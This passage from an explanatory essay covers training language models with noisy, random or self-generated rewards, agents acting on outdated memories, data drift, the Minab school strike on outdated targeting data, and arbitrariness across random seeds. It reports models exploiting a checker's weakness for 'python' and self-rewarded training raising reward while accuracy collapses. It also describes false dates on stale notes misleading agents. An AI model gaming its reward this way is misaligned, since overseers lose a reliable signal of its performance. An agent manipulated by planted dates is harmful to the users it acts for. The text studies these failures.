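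But J does not fully predict how training turns out. In the same experiments, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were wrong, although J was still 0.4. Rad and colleagues found that false positives did more damage than false negatives at the same J. Their models scored 14.6 when false positives dominated and 16.0 when false negatives did, against 20.8 without errors. Slower learning can also give a worse result when training time is fixed. El Mansouri and colleagues (2026), who trained for a fixed time with a penalty for moving away from the original model, measured losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points from random errors. The formula also doesn't account for errors that a model can learn to trigger, such as the checker's weakness for "python".

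### The dispute over random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, improved a language model by rewarding its answers at random, although a coin toss has a J of zero and so should not improve a model on average. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO, which raises the probability of answers with above-average rewards for their question and lowers that of the others. Each answer received a 1 or a 0 at random. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%, compared with a rise of 29.1 points when the rewards were correct.

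Setting the probability of a random reward of 1 to 0.7, 0.3 or even 0.001 eventually led to gains of 15 to 20 points, while setting it to zero changed nothing. The effect depended heavily on the model being trained. Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models, or made them worse.

Right answers received most of the rewards because most of the answers were right. This doesn't explain the result, because right answers also received most of the below-average marks, which GRPO penalises. Three other explanations are more serious.

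Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to clipping, a safeguard in GRPO. GRPO uses each batch of answers for several updates. Once a token's probability has risen or fallen by more than a fifth since the model wrote the batch, clipping blocks updates that would move it further but allows those that would move it back. A token that starts at 50% can cross both limits, 40% and 60%. For a token that starts at 85%, the limits are 68% and 102%, so clipping can block decreases in its probability but never increases. Over time, random rewards therefore make the model's likely choices even likelier.

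In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one such choice was to reason by writing Python code without running it. Before training, 65% of its MATH-500 answers contained code, and 60.9% of those were right, compared with 28% of the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers containing code to 95.6%. The researchers also got much of the benefit without training by making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its accuracy by 15 points. The word "Python" had ruined a model's decimal arithmetic in Egashira and colleagues' experiments, but it helped here because this model was good at reasoning in code.

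The switch to code probably explains only part of the improvement. If each style had kept its original accuracy, the switch would have added only about 10 points, and Shao and colleagues present it as a case study. When they turned clipping off, there was no reliable improvement. Some runs improved by chance and others got worse.

**Memorised test questions.** Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the MATH-500 test problems. When they gave it the first 60% of each problem, it completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the truncated problems correctly. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer set of problems, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%. Wu and colleagues accept that clipping favours likely tokens, but think that on MATH-500 those tokens reproduce memorised answers.

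They then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised, each with 5 or 10 steps. Correct rewards improved the model steadily. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains at 5 steps and none at 10, and reversed rewards quickly ruined the model, as a J of −1 predicts. Shao and colleagues had seen a similar contrast on AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended, where rewards based on anything other than the correct answers changed scores by −0.4 to 4.5 points. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also starts from the hypothesis that such training switches a model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

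Part of the apparent gain may have come from a low starting point. Wu and colleagues noticed that the official chat template, a standard wrapper for questions, sharply lowered the untrained Qwen models' scores. Much of the improvement on MATH-500 only restored the performance the model already had without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a similar criticism of several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, arguing that training should at least beat what better prompting can achieve without it.

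**Model strength.** Chen and colleagues reject both explanations. In their runs, Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the ordinary training signal was at least 17 times larger than the correction from clipping. They think random rewards help models that already answer most of the training questions correctly. A version of Llama that had learned from a stronger model's answers improved from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before unclipped training became unstable and performance fell sharply. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may also have seen the test, improved little.

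The runs are better evidence than the calculation. With random rewards, the ordinary signal averages zero, so its size matters less than it seems to. Its random pushes partly cancel, so their total grows with the square root of the number of steps, while the total of pushes in a constant direction grows in proportion to the number of steps. A constant push 17 times smaller could therefore catch up after about 300 steps, which is how long Shao and colleagues trained.

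Chen and colleagues' theory of model strength also has a gap. They show that when a model writes G answers to a question and n are right, a random reward reduces the signal that a correct reward would have given the right answers by an average of n(G−n)/G. With 16 answers, the loss is 4 if 8 are right and 1.75 if 14 are right. But n(G−n)/G is also the size of the correct signal, so on average the whole signal is lost, however strong the model is. The result helps explain why strong models are more stable in training, but not why they improve.

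The experiments also do not separate the effect of memorized problems from that of the model's ability. Chen and colleagues say that both the original Llama and the model used to train its stronger version showed signs of having seen MATH-500. The arithmetic problems that Wu and colleagues used were new but difficult, so random rewards might have failed there because the model was weak at arithmetic of that kind. A better test would use new problems that the model already solves most of the time.

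The most recent evidence makes it harder to treat this as peculiar to Qwen. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes coin-toss training in which the "questions" were strings of random tokens. When an instruction to solve the maths problem was placed before the random tokens, an OLMo-2 model's accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The result was sharply different without the instruction. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The training questions had no answers for the model to recall, though it could still have remembered some of the test.

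Gupta and Joshi consider the mechanism an open question, and that seems right. The studies differ in their prompts, models and clipping, and each explanation could be true of some runs. In all the explanations, the gain comes from something already in the model, just as Staddon and Simmelhag attributed the pigeons' pecking to behavior the birds already had. Nobody has yet shown that random rewards taught a model mathematics it could not do before. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues warn that large gains from random rewards need not reflect an improvement in capability.

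### Rewards that a model gives itself

Correct answers are expensive to collect, so some developers let the model supply its own reward. The usual method is a majority vote:

1. The model writes several answers to a question.
2. The program takes the most common answer as if it were correct.
3. Every answer that agrees with it gets a reward of 1, and the rest get 0.
4. Training makes the rewarded answers more likely, and the process starts again.

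Other methods reward confidence directly. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) gives one such formula, the average log-probability that the model assigned to the tokens it wrote. The model scores well by writing tokens it already gave a high probability.

All these methods *sharpen* the model, concentrating probability on answers it already favoured. Suppose a model gives one answer 40% of the time, more than any other, and each round of training multiplies the odds of that answer by 1.5. Over three rounds, its probability rises from 40% to 50%, 60% and then 69%. The calculation is the same whether the answer is right or wrong. He et al. conclude that sharpening works when the model's confidence correlates with correctness and fails badly when it does not.

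Early in training, the rewards can be correct much more often than the majority answers they are based on. Zuo and colleagues (2025), who introduced the majority-vote method under the name TTRL, found that only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were. This can happen because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. If the majority answer is 12 and the correct one is 15, answers of 7, 9 and 31 correctly receive no reward. In their experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024. However, that test may have been in the Qwen models' training data, and when Shao and colleagues tried the method on other model families, it often had no benefit.

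As training continues, scattered wrong answers give way to systematic errors. Every self-generated reward that He and colleagues tested produced the same rise and fall, and they report that the timing of the collapse depended on the original model, not on engineering choices. In one of their majority-vote runs, according to Gupta and Joshi, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. Even the most stable settings collapsed by about step 1,000. In experiments by Ye and colleagues (2026), accuracy during training fell from 44.0% to 2.4% as the reward rose.

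Majority voting rewards a model when its answers agree with each other, whether or not they are correct. The easiest way to earn full reward is therefore to give the same answer to every question. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat et al., 2025) was among the first papers to analyse this weakness.

Average accuracy can hide the damage for a while. Lin and colleagues (2026), whose results Gupta and Joshi also summarise, pooled results from three models and found that the models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and learned to solve only 0.7%. Average accuracy still stayed level or rose, because the models became more consistent on the problems they could still solve.

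### How early votes can decide the answer

When two answers are almost equally popular, chance can decide which of them sharpening turns into a near-certainty. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, calculate the odds. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question 8 times and the votes are 4 for B, 3 for D and 1 for another option. In the simplest version of their update, each answer's score changes by η times

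(share of votes) × (1 − winner's share) for the winner, and

−(share of votes) × (winner's share) for every other answer.

B gains 0.25η, D loses 0.19η and the other option loses 0.06η. The gap between B and D grows by 0.44η, even if the two were equally likely before the vote. Unlike the constant reward for the clinic, which produced no drift, the majority vote favours whichever option is ahead. B is now more likely to win the next vote, which would increase its lead further.

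Let ζ be the initial gap between the scores of the two leading answers. Hwang and colleagues prove that, for small steps and a separate score for each answer,

probability that the runner-up wins → probability that Y > ζ / (σ√η)

where Y is a standard normal random number and σ measures the accumulated noise of the votes. An exact tie gives each answer a chance of one half. In one of their examples the runner-up wins 30% of the time. By the same formula, a step size a quarter as large would double the right-hand side of the inequality and cut this chance to about 15%. Smaller steps mean that more votes count before the outcome is settled, so that luck in a few of them matters less.

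In most simulated runs, the eventual winner took the lead for good long before it reached 95%, the level at which the researchers consider a question locked in. The researchers continued training on 1,792 questions after they had locked in, and none switched to another answer. By that stage the model gives the same answer nearly every time, so asking it again will not reveal that different early votes would have produced another answer.

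In a real network, the answers' scores depend on shared parameters, so changing the score of an uncommon answer also changes the scores of the most common ones. If B is more closely connected than D to the answers that are becoming less common, B's score falls with theirs, and D may overtake B even if it started behind. When training steps are small, this effect can outweigh the noise and largely determine in advance which answer wins. The result then depends less on chance, but it still does not depend on which answer is correct.

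Hwang and colleagues tested a version of the theory that includes these connections by fine-tuning three models from two families on multiple-choice questions. They computed the odds before training, without fitting anything to the results, yet their forecasts were better than those of a standard statistical model fitted to the outcomes. The version without the connections failed badly unless they multiplied its step size by 12 to 40. The theory covers single-token answers from a fixed list, so it does not apply directly to long mathematical solutions.

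### When self-generated rewards work

Self-generated rewards remain useful for short training on small sets of problems. He and colleagues found that such training avoided collapse even when the model's initial preference was wrong on every problem, and they recommend it for adapting a model to the questions it is currently answering. They also found that counting the training steps before a model collapses is a quick way to predict how much it would gain from training with correct rewards.

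A modest amount of outside information makes a large difference in longer training. In results that Gupta and Joshi compile, Chen and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one in the random-reward dispute, accepted a majority answer only if a program could formally prove it. In one comparison, their models averaged 35.40 across nine tests, against 35.56 with correct answers. Liao and colleagues (2026) used a much weaker check, which was right in only 25% to 39% of the cases it approved. When they used it to adjust the weight of each vote, the results beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and test, but using it to discard votes made the results worse. Wang and colleagues (2026) obtained correct answers for 20% of the problems. This prevented collapse when they chose the problems deliberately, but not when they picked them at random.

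## Deciding on outdated data

A program trained with correct rewards learns what was right at the time of training. If the world then changes, the program can keep issuing decisions that fit the old conditions. The outdated part may be the record it reads, the relation it has learned between inputs and target, or, in an AI agent, the notes it keeps in memory.

### Records, relations and memories

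Suppose the clerk for district 7 has been off sick since Friday, so on Tuesday the mobile clinic's spreadsheet still shows Friday's cases. To correct it, somebody only has to enter the new figures.

Faster data entry would not help in district 6. Young families there have switched to the booking app, so the program's rule gives wrong results even with the latest call count. Somebody has to refit the rule or add the app's bookings to its inputs.

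An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks in several steps, often with tools such as a calendar. Many agents keep notes from earlier sessions. Suppose an agent plans the clinic's stops and has a note that the van parks at the primary school in district 7. Last week a nurse told it that builders had dug up the school's car park. Unlike the spreadsheet, the agent's memory contains the newer information, so the agent could work out that the van needs another site, but it may still send the van to the school.

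### Types of drift

Statisticians classify changes in the relation between inputs and target by which probabilities change. Here, x is the data the program receives about a person, and y is whether that person is ill.

*Covariate shift* is a change in how often each input occurs, p(x), while the chance of illness for a given input, p(y|x), stays the same. If the program uses age, a new retirement home in district 3 causes a covariate shift, provided its residents are ill as often as other people their age. The correct rule has not changed, but the program may have learned it from very few people over 80.

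*Label shift* is a change in how common illness is, p(y), while the distribution of inputs from ill people and from healthy people, p(x|y), stays the same. This happens when flu makes more people ill, but ill people are as likely to ring the booking line as before.

*Concept drift* is a change in the relation itself, as when half of the ill people who used to ring switch to the app. Some invented figures show the difference between label shift and concept drift:

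| Situation | People who are ill | Ill people who ring | Healthy people who ring | Calls per 100 people | Callers who are ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the designers built the program | 5% | 80% | 10% | 13.5 | 30% |
| Label shift: flu arrives | 20% | 80% | 10% | 24 | 67% |
| Concept drift: half of the ill callers use the app | 5% | 40% | 10% | 11.5 | 17% |

Label shift changes the share of callers who are ill, so it also changes p(y|x), and some authors would count it as a form of concept drift. But after a label shift, the health service only needs to re-estimate how common illness is and apply Bayes' theorem, whereas after the switch to the app it needs to learn again how people who are ill behave.

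Concept drift is also harder to notice. If calls fall from 13.5 to 11.5 per 100 people, a program based on the old calling habits would estimate that illness had fallen from 5% to about 2%. A statistical alarm on the inputs could detect the fall in calls, but it could not show whether people had recovered or had downloaded an app to use instead of calling.

### When old data is worse than none

How old can a record get before the program would do better without it? Let X be the number of people in a district who need care, with a known average and variance σ². Suppose the correlation between one day's value and the next is ρ, and between values k days apart ρ^k. If the program uses a k-day-old value as though it were today's, its mean squared error is

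σ² + σ² − 2σ²ρ^k = 2σ²(1 − ρ^k)

The two variances are those of today's value and the old one, and the last term comes from the correlation between them. A program with no recent data could guess the average every day, with a mean squared error of σ². Using the old value gives a larger error than this when 2(1 − ρ^k) is greater than 1, that is, when ρ^k is below one half. With ρ = 0.9, ρ^k is 0.53 on day 6 and 0.48 on day 7, so from day 7 the program would do better to guess the average. As the old value ages further, the error from using it approaches twice that of guessing the average, because the old value's random variation is added to today's.

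The program can avoid this by discounting the old value. Suppose it multiplies the old value's distance from the average by some number c. The error is then σ²(1 + c² − 2cρ^k), which is smallest when c = ρ^k. Substituting this gives

σ²(1 − ρ^(2k))

This never exceeds σ², however old the data. Here are the errors for ρ = 0.9, as multiples of σ²:

| Age of data in days | ρ^k | Old value treated as fresh | Old value discounted | Average only |
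|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.53 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.48 | 1.04 | 0.77 | 1 |
| 14 | 0.23 | 1.54 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 30 | 0.04 | 1.92 | 1.00 | 1 |

The harm thus comes from treating old data as fresh. The excess error is σ²(1 − ρ^k)², which is tiny after a day and large after a month. It also depends heavily on how quickly the quantity changes, so no single expiry date suits every column of a spreadsheet. With ρ = 0.99, the old value takes 69 days to become no better than the average, but with ρ = 0.5 it takes only one.

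Discounting changes the clinic's destination mainly when some records are older than others. Say districts 4 and 7 both average 40 cases. District 4's latest entry is 60 cases, from 14 days ago, and district 7's is 55, from yesterday. A program that ignores the dates sends the clinic to district 4. With the discount, it estimates 44.6 cases for district 4 and 53.5 for district 7, so it sends the clinic to district 7. If all the entries were equally old and the districts otherwise alike, discounting would leave their order unchanged. The clinic would still do better than a lottery on day 30, although the case numbers would be almost useless by then.

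The calculation assumes that the average and the correlation are known and stable. It also doesn't suit facts that change once and never change back. If 5% of surgeries close for good each year, an entry that lists a surgery as open and hasn't been checked for ten years has about a 40% chance of being wrong. When a mistake would be serious, averaging can't make such an entry safe to act on, so somebody has to check it.

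### The age of information

Engineers who design sensor networks study the same problem under the name *age of information*. *Real-Time Status* (Kaul, Yates and Gruteser, 2012) defines age as the time since the receiver's newest update was created. Age differs from delay. A report that arrives within a second has hardly any delay, but if no other report follows for a week, the receiver's information is a week old.

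Their best-known result is that sending updates more often can make the information older. Suppose reports arrive at random times, an office processes them in order of arrival, and each takes a random time that averages s. If the office is busy for a fraction u of the time, the average age of its information is

s · (1 + 1/u + u²/(1 − u))

If processing takes an hour on average and nurses send a report every ten hours, the age of the office's information is 11.0 hours, because the office spends most of its time waiting for a new report. At about one report every two hours, the age falls to 3.5 hours. At nine reports every ten hours, it rises again to 10.2 hours, because new reports are held up behind old ones. An office that always took the newest report first and discarded the rest would largely avoid the queue.

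Age alone doesn't determine how useful a record is. Sun and Cyr (2018), in *Information Aging through Queues*, measure freshness by the mutual information between the received data and the present state. For normally distributed values with a day-to-day correlation of 0.9, this is 1.20 bits after one day and 0.19 bits after seven. It approaches zero without reaching it, so decisions based on old data are seldom strictly arbitrary, but they may come very close. Maatouk and colleagues (2020) proposed the *age of incorrect information*, which grows only while the receiver's information is wrong, so a ten-year-old entry for a doctor's surgery that is still open would score zero.

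### Google Flu Trends and the ageing of models

Google Flu Trends is an early and well-documented case in which fresh data gave worse estimates than old data. From 2008, Google used the frequency of certain searches to estimate how many visits to American doctors were for flu-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published the official figures with a delay of about two weeks, and the search data was meant to fill that gap.

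*The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) found that Google Flu Trends' estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. It also compared them with a simple projection from the delayed CDC figures and the usual seasonal pattern. The mean absolute error was 0.486 for Google Flu Trends, 0.311 for the projection and 0.232 for a model that combined the two. The projection was more accurate because the CDC figures, though delayed, still measured the same thing as before. The search data were current, but the relation between searching and being ill had apparently changed.

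Google may have caused much of this change. It had begun to suggest related search terms and to show possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms, and Lazer and colleagues point out that both could increase flu searches among people without flu. They infer this from the timing and could not test it directly. Drift also doesn't explain all of the error, because Google had picked its search terms from 50 million candidates to match only 1,152 data points. Some of the terms therefore tracked winter rather than flu, and the original version missed the out-of-season flu pandemic of 2009. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

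Vela and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal Quality Degradation in AI Models*, trained four standard types of model on each of 32 datasets from health care, transport, finance and weather. They tested the models at later and later dates without retraining them, and quality declined over time in 91% of the combinations of model and dataset. Some models got slowly worse, while others worked well for a long time and then failed abruptly. In some cases the typical error hardly changed but large errors became more common, which an average would conceal. Different models also aged differently on the same data, so knowing how fast the data changes is not enough to set a date for retraining.

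These models were small by today's standards, and the study measured prediction errors, not the harm from decisions. Deployed systems can also perform poorly for several reasons at once, as Epic's model for predicting sepsis in hospitals did. But the result makes it unsafe to assume that a model that passed its tests at launch still works.

### Agents that act on old memories

An agent with a long memory has to notice when a new fact cancels an old one. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 400 invented scenarios. In one, a user tells an assistant that they cycle to work every day, then months later mentions having broken a leg. The later message doesn't mention cycling, but the assistant should stop assuming that the user cycles. The researchers hide the two conversations among unrelated ones, up to 150,000 tokens in all, and then ask three questions. The first asks whether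 the user still cycles to work. The second assumes so and asks for a bike maintenance plan. The third just asks for a commuting plan for the week.

The best of the existing systems they tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55.2% right overall. GPT-5.4 got 15.7%. Gemini's results varied greatly with the question:

| Question | The same fact changed, such as the user's city | A related fact changed, such as the user's health |
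|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the old fact still holds | 92% | 69% |
| Takes the old fact for granted | 30% | 14% |
| Depends on the new fact but mentions neither | 71% | 55% |

Gemini usually recognised that a fact was outdated when asked about it directly, but it often went along with a request that assumed the fact was still true. Asking an agent directly about an outdated fact therefore makes the agent look more reliable than it will be in use.

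Better retrieval would solve only part of the problem. LightMem, a separate memory system, found the newer evidence for 77.5% of the direct questions, but its answers still failed in 56.1% of those cases. When new evidence came in, LightMem often retrieved the old entry too, but it flagged only 3.3% of those old entries for an update. The rest stayed in memory alongside the new evidence.

The scores should be treated with some caution. A language model wrote the scenarios, though human experts checked them, and another language model graded the answers, agreeing with human graders 95.8% of the time. Some of the expected inferences are also debatable. In one example, a user who had settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during a spell of dry heat, and the assistant is supposed to conclude that the user has moved, though it might be wiser to ask. Newer models have also appeared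 since the test, so agents may now be able to score above 55.2%.

In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) examine which features of an old note make a model follow it. They asked four Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, to choose among three actions, such as which room to book. When an outdated note was the only information available, the models followed it 92% to 100% of the time. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the models had no way to tell from the prompt that the note was wrong.

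The more informative experiments also put the current value in the prompt, marked as current. The smallest model followed an old note without a false date in 19% of cases, and the other three essentially never did. When a false date made the note appear newer than the current value, the most misleading version, the 8-billion-parameter model followed it every time. The effect appeared even when the false date was only one day later, and it was stronger in the two larger models. Hu and Ramachandran suggest that larger models read dates more accurately and are therefore easier to mislead with a wrong one.

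Following the later date is normally sensible, so this experiment is as much about corrupted dates as about models that accept them too readily. A discount for age, like the one for the clinic's records, would fail in the same way. Labelling each item with its source and date raised accuracy from 41% to 95% in the largest model but only from 49% to 79% in the smallest. Removing the outdated item brought all four models to at least 95%. The experiment used short, fixed prompts instead of working tools, and its results are not direct evidence about much larger models.

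*When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) shows that an outdated fact can do harm beyond taking up space in the prompt. The researchers gave two models four numbered statements, told them that higher numbers replace lower ones, and asked 74 questions. When the prompt contained the newest fact and three unrelated statements, both models answered every question correctly. The researchers then replaced one unrelated statement with the outdated version of the fact, which kept the amount of text roughly constant. Accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B, and in all 50 new errors the model gave the outdated answer.

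The "new" facts in this benchmark are made up, and the outdated ones are often true. For example, one question asks who wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*. The older statement names Pierre Beaumarchais, who did write it, and the newer one names Thomas Kyd. A model that answers "Beaumarchais" may be drawing on its training, prompted by the old statement. Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of training from that of the old statement, and suggest repeating the test with unfamiliar names or with the order reversed.

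*When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) tested tool-using agents on simulated customer support, IT operations and personal assistance tasks. The agents had to act on a revised fact, for example by paying a refund whose amount the customer had renegotiated. Across three models and the three kinds of task, success ranged from 30% to 95% with a memory that searches past sessions for similar text, from 80% to 100% with one that rewrites a running summary after each session, and from 70% to 100% with one that overwrites old facts. Agents with the search-based memory used the correct value in only 30 of the 55 cases where it was in their context. Claude Sonnet 5, a newer model, showed the same pattern on one set of tasks, succeeding 75% of the time with search and 100% with each of the other two memories.

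An agent can score low without having been misled by its memory. Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes quoted the correct new amount but refused to pay it without a supervisor's approval, because the only evidence for the change was the customer's word. This may be the right response, since an agent that lets every new message overwrite its memory is easy to defraud.

In these studies, which use invented facts and mostly scripted conversations, retiring an outdated fact when the new one arrives works better than storing both and relying on the model to pick the right one. Chao and colleagues built a prototype that does this, and it raised GPT-4o-mini's score on their benchmark from 8.7% to 68.0%. However, it scored only 32% and 43% on requests that mentioned neither fact, and it relies on a list of categories that its designers drew up in advance.

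### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during a school day. Counts of the dead differ. Iranian officials said at least 175 people died, according to The New York Times (2026). *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that in early April the prosecutor in Minab put the final toll at 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers. Airwars, a research group that documents civilian casualties, has identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children, and its *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* gives a range of 157 to 168. Airwars' count is the easiest to check because the group publishes the names and ages.

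The school building had once belonged to a neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite images examined by The New York Times show that a fence separated it from the base by 2016 at the latest. They also show public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. The school had a website and had been visible online for years, according to a Reuters investigation carried in The Business Standard, *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

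On 11 March The New York Times, citing people familiar with the preliminary findings, reported that American military investigators had found the United States responsible. Officers at Central Command, which ran the campaign, had derived the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, which still classified the building as a military target. Officers are supposed to check old data against recent imagery, and the investigators did not yet know why nobody had. Two sources also told Reuters that the intelligence appeared to be out of date (Ali and Stewart, 2026, *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data*).

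According to a Bloomberg investigation published in June and summarised by the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026), an intelligence analyst studying possible targets in 2019 saw that the site listed as a naval base now contained a primary school. The analyst recorded this in a system not connected to the official target database, and the information never reached commanders. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* gives a similar account. The story rests on Bloomberg's anonymous sources. If it is true, the strike relied on outdated data even though the correct information had been on record for more than six years.

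Nobody outside the investigation can yet say whether artificial intelligence contributed. The American military used the Maven Smart System, a program that combines intelligence from many sources and helps select targets, throughout the campaign, but Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, calls its role in this strike unclear. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that human error was more probable. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports, second-hand, an argument that Maven adopted the old classification and passed it on without sufficient review. Later Bloomberg reporting, in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, contradicts the officials' account. It lists over-reliance on AI among the causes that investigators found, along with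 flawed intelligence and outdated imagery. Without the investigators' report, outsiders cannot tell what the over-reliance consisted of.

An outdated entry can cause such a strike even without AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people after the CIA, working partly from outdated maps, mistook it for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The laws of war require an attacker to check its targets, whatever tools it uses. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that this means doing everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and that the reported findings show a violation of those laws rather than a blameless mistake.

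The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. By June it had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the neighbouring base, according to Airwars' incident record (2026). In mid-October, The Straits Times reported that senior Pentagon officials intended to withhold the investigators' report until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest, although officials said it had been nearly complete for months. Officially, the Pentagon said that the investigation was still under way and that it had no updates.

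## Decisions that change with the random seed

A program's decision may depend more on chance than on the case it is deciding, even when the program has the right target, an informative reward and current data. If the health service trained its dispatch program twice with different random seeds, the two versions might send the mobile clinic to different districts on the same morning. Some programs even change their answer when somebody asks the same question again.

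### Bias and variance

Suppose 50 people in district 7 need care. The health service asks two programs to estimate the number, and puts the same question to each of them ten times:

| Program | Answers | Average answer | Squared bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 40 every time | 40 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Scattered | 58, 42, 50, 66, 38, 44, 62, 34, 50, 56 | 50 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

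The two programs have the same mean squared error for different reasons. Write y for the true number, f for the answer on one run and m for the average answer. Then

average of (f − y)² = (m − y)² + average of (f − m)²

because the answers' distances from their own average cancel out, which removes the cross term. The first term on the right is the squared *bias*, the part of the error that recurs in the same direction. The second is the *variance*, the part that changes from run to run. Most real programs have some of each. If a program's answers averaged 44 and had a variance of 64, its mean squared error would also be 100, of which bias would contribute 36.

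Averaging n independent answers divides the variance by n but does not change the bias. Averaging ten answers would reduce the scattered program's expected squared error to 10, while the steady program's would remain 40. Anyone who repeats the question will immediately see that the scattered program's answers vary, but may mistake the steady program's consistency for accuracy.

Variance can help with yes-or-no decisions. If the right answer is yes and a program outputs yes on 30% of runs, then without variance it would output its usual answer, no, and be wrong every time.

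### Two sources of chance

Chance can enter during training through the random seed and through the developers' choice of past cases, which is partly luck. Once training ends, an ordinary credit-scoring model gives an applicant the same answer every time, so she cannot tell that another training run would have given her a different one.

Chance can also enter when a finished model runs. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token and usually picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. Developers control this randomness with a setting called *temperature*. At zero, the model should always pick the most likely token, but its answers may still vary because computers round numbers as they add them. The order of additions therefore affects the result slightly, and on a busy server that order can depend on other users' requests.

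Asking a finished model the same question repeatedly measures only the randomness in how it answers. It would miss, for example, an answer that a few chance votes had settled during training. To measure the randomness in training, researchers have to train the model again.

### Retraining on different samples

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, did this on a large scale. They drew many random samples from the same training data, trained a model on each, and compared the models' verdicts on people whom none of them had seen. Their measure is *self-consistency*, the probability that two models from the same training procedure decide a case alike. If a share p of all the possible models would say yes to a person, then

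self-consistency = p² + (1 − p)² = 1 − 2p(1 − p)

This is 1 when every model agrees and 0.5 when they split evenly. To estimate it from B trained models, of which B₁ say yes and B₀ say no, the researchers used

1 − 2·B₀·B₁ / (B(B − 1))

Self-consistency was usually measured across 101 trained models. A vote of 91 to 10 gives a score of 0.82, and a vote of 51 to 50 gives 0.495. The measure does not use the correct answer, so models can be perfectly self-consistent and all wrong.

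Four of the datasets are standard in research on algorithmic fairness. COMPAS records whether American defendants were arrested again, Old Adult uses census records to show whether people earned over $50,000, and the other two cover credit in Germany and Taiwan. Because most of these are small, the researchers added newer census data from California, 244,107 mortgage applications from New York and 576,978 from Texas. They tried five common types of model, from logistic regression to small neural networks.

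With random forest models on COMPAS, about half of the people had a self-consistency below 0.7, which means that more than 18% of the models classed them differently from the majority. For nearly a quarter of the people, self-consistency was close to 0.5, so whether a model classed them as likely reoffenders was in effect a coin flip. On Old Adult, most people scored above 0.9, though predictions were less consistent for men than for women.

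These figures describe models that the researchers trained on the COMPAS data, not the commercial risk tool the dataset is named after. The models differed in their training samples, which is a larger change than a different seed alone. But a developer who trains one model on one sample is in the same position as someone who picks one of the 101 models without looking at the rest.

### Abstaining and averaging

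The researchers then had the 101 models vote, and the program declined to decide when self-consistency was below 0.75, which happens when more than about 15% of the models dissent. On Old Adult, a single random forest was wrong about 17% of the time. The voting program was wrong in 8% of the cases it decided. It would have been wrong in close to 40% of the cases it declined, which a human would have to decide instead.

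Someone has to decide the cases that the program declines, and under this rule it would decline almost half of all cases on COMPAS. Cooper and colleagues therefore tried a second method, in which each voter was itself a majority vote of many models. These voters agreed more often, so the program declined fewer cases, but its error rate on Old Adult rose to 14%.

Averaging, unlike abstaining, can make a decision stable even when the evidence for it is weak. If 51% of all possible models would reject an applicant, a vote of 101 models rejects her about 58% of the time, so retraining might well reverse the decision. A vote of 10,001 models rejects her about 98% of the time, though the evidence against her is still just as weak. A later check of the program's consistency would then find nothing wrong with her case.

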